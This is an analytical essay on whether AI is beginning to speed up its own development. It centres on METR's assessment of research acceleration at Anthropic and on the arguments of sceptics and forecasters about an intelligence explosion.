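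Poor judgement can also keep a capable model from being useful. Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's newest model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is also negative.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected a gap of this kind. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. The essay distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and changing how people work. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor, and the big gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. On this view, better models arrive quickly, but hospitals,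 courts and firms change slowly.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superhuman ability is possible in most fields. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, they argue that many tasks have a high "irreducible error" because the events involved are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. If a candidate has a 60 per cent chance of winning an election, for example, no forecaster can do better than to say 60 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting such events.

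Their account of adoption fits the Census figures well. But like Brooks's warning about slow deployment, it matters less for self-improvement inside an AI company. If self-improvement worked, the models would keep getting better even if slow adoption delayed the effects on everyone else.

The argument about randomness is strongest for predictions of what large numbers of people will do. It is weaker for design, because a designer can try again when the first attempt fails. Nobody has shown that human researchers are close to the limit of what is possible in designing chips or training methods, and AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that they weren't close to it in that field.

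### Being right about the direction

Williams, who calls himself a responsible sceptic, thinks both sides should separate the direction of change from its speed. In his essay of 22 November, he describes believers as holding that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then transform the world within years. Each claim combines a direction with a speed or scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and the transformation more gradual than believers expect.

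Williams starts from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, which Thorstad also uses. A sceptic who follows it can still end up with a probability worth worrying about. If she gives the believers a 1 per cent chance of being right, then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if they are right as if they are wrong, she should raise her estimate to about 9 per cent. Williams says that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that this should weigh heavily when societies decide what to do.

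His distinction is useful, but it supports the believers less than his title, *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, suggests. The singularity is a prediction about speed. If AI gradually takes over research during the next 40 years and people adapt as it happens, there will have been no singularity, even though the believers were right about the direction. Many critics already agree with them about the direction. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without people, and Chollet is trying to build a system that does.

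The direction of AI progress matters more than its speed for what people should do now. Someone who doubts that AI will advance quickly can support better testing or plans for job losses, and still oppose emergency measures that make sense only if superintelligence is a year away.

### Great change without an explosion

The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, argues that AI could transform the economy even if intelligence has diminishing returns. He thinks machines are already smarter than people in many ways, but he sees no large disruption to employment and only decent growth in productivity. Like Chollet, he suspects that some abilities have a ceiling close to the human level. Smith says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but sounds like a fairly smart ordinary person when he talks about where to have lunch.

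Smith expects large gains for other reasons. People can't quickly increase the number of human minds, but they can build more data centres and robots. Suppose machines could do all the work, and each year a country's machines produced output worth a third of their own value. If the country spent 30 per cent of that output on more machines, and none wore out, its stock of machines and its output would grow by 10 per cent a year, doubling about every seven years. That is several times faster than rich countries grow now, but the growth rate would stay constant rather than accelerate explosively.

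Someone who expects a singularity could reply that Smith's argument leaves out research. Growth may still accelerate if some machines are used to make the others more productive. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Smith doesn't resolve that question, and the argument doesn't require an answer to it.

He also thinks AI could collect practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Zeiss makes the mirrors for the most advanced chip-making machines, and Smith says even its own staff can't fully explain how, because each of them knows different small tricks. A firm that recorded its workers with cameras and sensors could have AI look for these tricks, suggest changes and test them. The AI would need to keep track of far more detail than the workers can, but it wouldn't have to be cleverer than them. Each test would still have to wait for the glass to cool, and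 workers may not want to train their replacement.

Smith's most speculative idea is that the world contains "cloud laws", regularities that are real but too complicated for any person to grasp. Linguists failed for decades to reduce language to simple rules, but language models learned to use it from examples. He hopes that AI will find similar patterns in economics or in the behaviour of plasmas. Plasma physicists can repeat an experiment thousands of times to produce data for a model, but economists can't rerun the world economy.

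## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

Smith's data centres and robots could transform an economy without any AI improving its successors, but a singularity requires that improvement. Until recently, outsiders could only guess how much AI was improving its successors. Anthropic then invited METR to find out how fast the company's models were improving and how much AI was contributing to that progress. METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later.

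### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people and around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Mowshowitz quotes a list of what METR could see, including test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms, the size of its teams, its spending on agents and its staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive.

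In return, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and the company cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, though a company with a lead to protect would probably give it anyway.

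The public can examine an analysis of test scores, but it has to trust METR for most of the other evidence, and METR itself thinks this requires more trust than is ideal. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is one reason to give its judgement some weight.

### What METR found

METR's estimate that progress had nearly doubled in speed comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version of the estimate, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

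METR's overall conclusion is a little more cautious. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Members of the team disagreed with each other.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the company is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, that would attribute 0.72 of the 0.9 increase to AI, and without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. The 80 per cent is the hardest of METR's main figures to check because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it.

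METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but wouldn't explain why it has lasted. She adds that it began around when Claude could first write code for hours on its own. The timing suggests that Claude contributed, but an AI company changes many things in any one month.

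Anthropic's researchers mostly use the models as assistants. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", but saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Rodriguez says Claude was doing almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in 2026, and about a quarter of it by August, with people supervising.

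Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, extended that trend. Mowshowitz reports that Todd projected Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The second date is less certain than the first because the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest.

Claude also writes more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If a researcher used to spend a fifth of her time writing code, handing all of it to Claude lets her do at most 25 per cent more work in the same time.

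METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next twelve months. Thorstad argues that a single step that is hard to speed up can slow the whole process. If Anthropic had already reached such a step, there should have been some sign of it. But METR isn't confident in its conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. A bottleneck may also go unnoticed until the rest of the work speeds up enough to reveal it.

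### Whether the rate really doubled

METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, though Rodriguez says almost all were around two.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Anthropic may also have been catching up with other developers, which is usually easier than going first. If so, the part of its gain that came from catching up should disappear once it is in front.

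Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using different reasoning. He points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that large runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's scores used to rise 10 points a year and then rose 19. If 5 of the 19 came from a single jump, the remaining 14 are only 1.4 times the old rate. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training compute, because a company's computing power can grow evenly over several years even if it uses an unusual amount on one model.

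Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. The reply is fair, but it doesn't help readers much if they haven't seen that evidence. Economist Karthik Tadepalli's work is more useful to them because he checked the result against public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but says he ended up convinced.

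The AECI's bias towards easily graded tasks may exaggerate the speed-up, but the index can also understate it. Rodriguez cites METR's point that scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### Why METR distrusts the twelvefold claim

Anthropic's employees describe a much larger gain. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

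The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging service. Infobae says METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the company. Under the bottleneck rule, a researcher who does 60 per cent of her work 12 times as fast, and the rest at her old speed, gets only 2.2 times as much done overall.

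People may also overestimate how much AI speeds them up by counting work they wouldn't otherwise have done. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." This is a real advantage, but if a researcher would have tried the best two ideas anyway, testing the other eight doesn't make her five times as productive.

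METR had raised similar doubts in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that Anthropic's staff survey had too few respondents, was poorly framed and offered answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had used the survey as evidence that AI could *not* yet automate research, so METR has distrusted staff surveys whichever conclusion they supported.

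### Anthropic's own threshold

The same review criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. By the summer, the company had a threshold for such a speedup in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. By the time it reaches this threshold, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

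Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster but, according to the company's public risk report in August, not yet twice as fast.

The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, though it conveniently put the company below its own threshold of two.

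METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes.

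Anthropic's later statements moved towards METR's view. In late September, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the technical document it published with Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz. The equivalent document for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a further filing that it has now met it.

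That announcement is partly a forecast, because Anthropic relied on progress it expects as well as progress it has observed, both of which count under its policy. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's analysis.

### Cotra's route to superintelligence within a year

Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment and hasn't seen the uncut version. She argues that doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as fast.

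The first separates the researchers' contribution from that of the chips. Better algorithms let a company get more out of each chip, so Anthropic has called them "compute multipliers". In her account,

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute.

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose training compute and the multipliers each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double total growth from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, the multipliers must contribute three, so they have to grow three times as fast. If training compute had contributed only a third of the original growth, they would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

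She then asks how much more work people must do to find better algorithms at that rate. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With experiment compute unchanged, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour and doubling it takes four times.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need more help from AI each month just to keep up the pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying their labour about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days while everyone else lives through one.

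She notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but the match only weakly supports either number. METR considers the staff poll very weak, and the estimate of ten relies on a square root, which assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. The model could as easily have used a different exponent. If labour matters more, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making discovery 2.5 times as fast takes only 3.7 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.3, it takes about 21 times.

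Cotra also argues that better models will speed up researchers further, and that the researchers will produce better models sooner as a result. If this acceleration compounds, she says, a "naive" extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. That condition is essentially Chalmers's third premise, that each gain in ability brings a large enough gain in the ability to improve AI. METR's finding makes the premise more plausible but doesn't establish it, because a doubled rate could also be the most that AI can provide for now.

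Several people who follow AI closely came to a similar view. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, and now says METR's report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three. Their surprise shows that informed people had not already assumed METR's result. But they are all reacting to the same report, so their agreement is little additional evidence for its findings.

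### Minutes of real work at OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam thinks such extrapolations start from the wrong measurements. In September, OpenAI published its models' monthly success rates from January to July on internal research tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model. OpenAI added a longer, more detailed series in November.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculates from these figures that the models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is generous because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting capability scores into METR's time horizons gives longer estimates of roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

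Part of the gap comes from which programmers METR times. It times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows a company's code may finish the same job up to ten times as fast. If an expert needs 16 minutes for a job, METR might record it as taking well over two hours. Even allowing for this difference, the estimates would still be too long by a factor of three or four. It also wouldn't explain why the gap is growing, which is Naam's stronger objection.

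Naam's figures suggest that agents are unlikely to run a research project alone next year. They are still consistent with AI speeding up research, because a model that works reliably for only a few minutes can save a lot of time. Suppose a 40-hour project consists of 150 pieces that would each take a person 16 minutes. A model that does each piece almost instantly but fails at one in five has essentially no chance of completing all 150. But if a researcher spends three minutes checking each piece and redoes the 30 that failed, she finishes in about 15 and a half hours, 2.6 times as fast as before.

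The example is invented and favorable to the model, since some mistakes take much longer to find. But it fits METR's account, in which AI assists researchers more than it works on its own. So Naam and METR could both be right about the present. They differ more about the future, because a process can't speed up without limit if a person has to check every piece.

Another reason for doubt comes from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found, according to Naam, that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and money also buys researchers, data and chips for experiments.

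Research spending also pays for AI agents. If a company spends far more on running its own models as researchers, an economist may record the bill as an input while METR credits the result of the same work to AI. An intelligence explosion depends on whether each dollar spent on those agents buys more progress than it did before. If it doesn't, progress can accelerate only as long as spending does.

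### Why a doubled rate is not yet an explosion

An explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising. After a single increase, however large, progress could still follow several paths. The table shows progress from the moment the rate doubles, measured in years at the old rate.

| What happens to the rate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is doubled for a year, then returns to the old rate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
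| It stays doubled | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| It doubles again every year | 2 | 6 | 14 |

The three futures are identical in the first column, and Anthropic's data extend only about that far. Rodriguez imagines faster progress than any of them show. The first two years' worth of progress would take a year, the next two years' worth six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks, so eight years of progress would fit into less than two.

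AI progress has nearly doubled in speed before without continuing to accelerate. This happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 per cent that October. The index then rose at a fairly constant pace for two years, so the large gain from a good new method did not lead to another of the same kind.

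If METR is right about its cause, the present speed-up differs from one produced by a new training method, because AI that helps with research can also help find the next advance. Even the middle row of the table would therefore be significant. If ideas keep getting harder to find, as Cotra assumes, Anthropic can hold a doubled rate only if AI's contribution keeps growing. Progress would then be fast and steady, as in the boundary case of Ord's growth model, where machines get better at research just quickly enough to offset the growing difficulty.

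### Telling a one-off gain from a compounding one

More time will help if people compare the right curves. Epoch AI applied a suitable method to four measures of capability. It fitted several curves, such as a straight line and a hyperbola, to part of the data, then checked which best predicted the rest. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. The same test on Anthropic's scores would be weak for now, since only a few models came after the change. The result would also need to hold on more than one measure, because a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another.

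A more direct test would measure how much each new model helps. Anthropic could randomly assign comparable research tasks to people working with the newest model, last year's model, or no model. Surveys suggest that the gain doubled within a few months, from sixfold to twelvefold. If a controlled comparison found a similar increase, and if the gains rose faster than the work got harder, the speed-up would be compounding. If the newest model helped only slightly more than the one before, the speed-up would look more like a one-off.

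To answer Imas and Garicano, companies would also have to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and agents, so economists could see whether progress per dollar is rising. If Anthropic was only catching up with other developers, its rate of progress should fall now that it is among the leaders, whereas a compounding loop should move it further ahead or appear at its rivals too.

Test scores can't show whether AI is taking over the parts of research that people still do. OpenAI's records are better evidence because they show success on real tasks by task length and over time. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, which Naam calls irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace. The most useful addition would be a separate record of success over time on work that no computer can check, such as deciding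 which experiments are worth running. If success on that work stays flat while everything else improves, people will remain the slowest part of the process.
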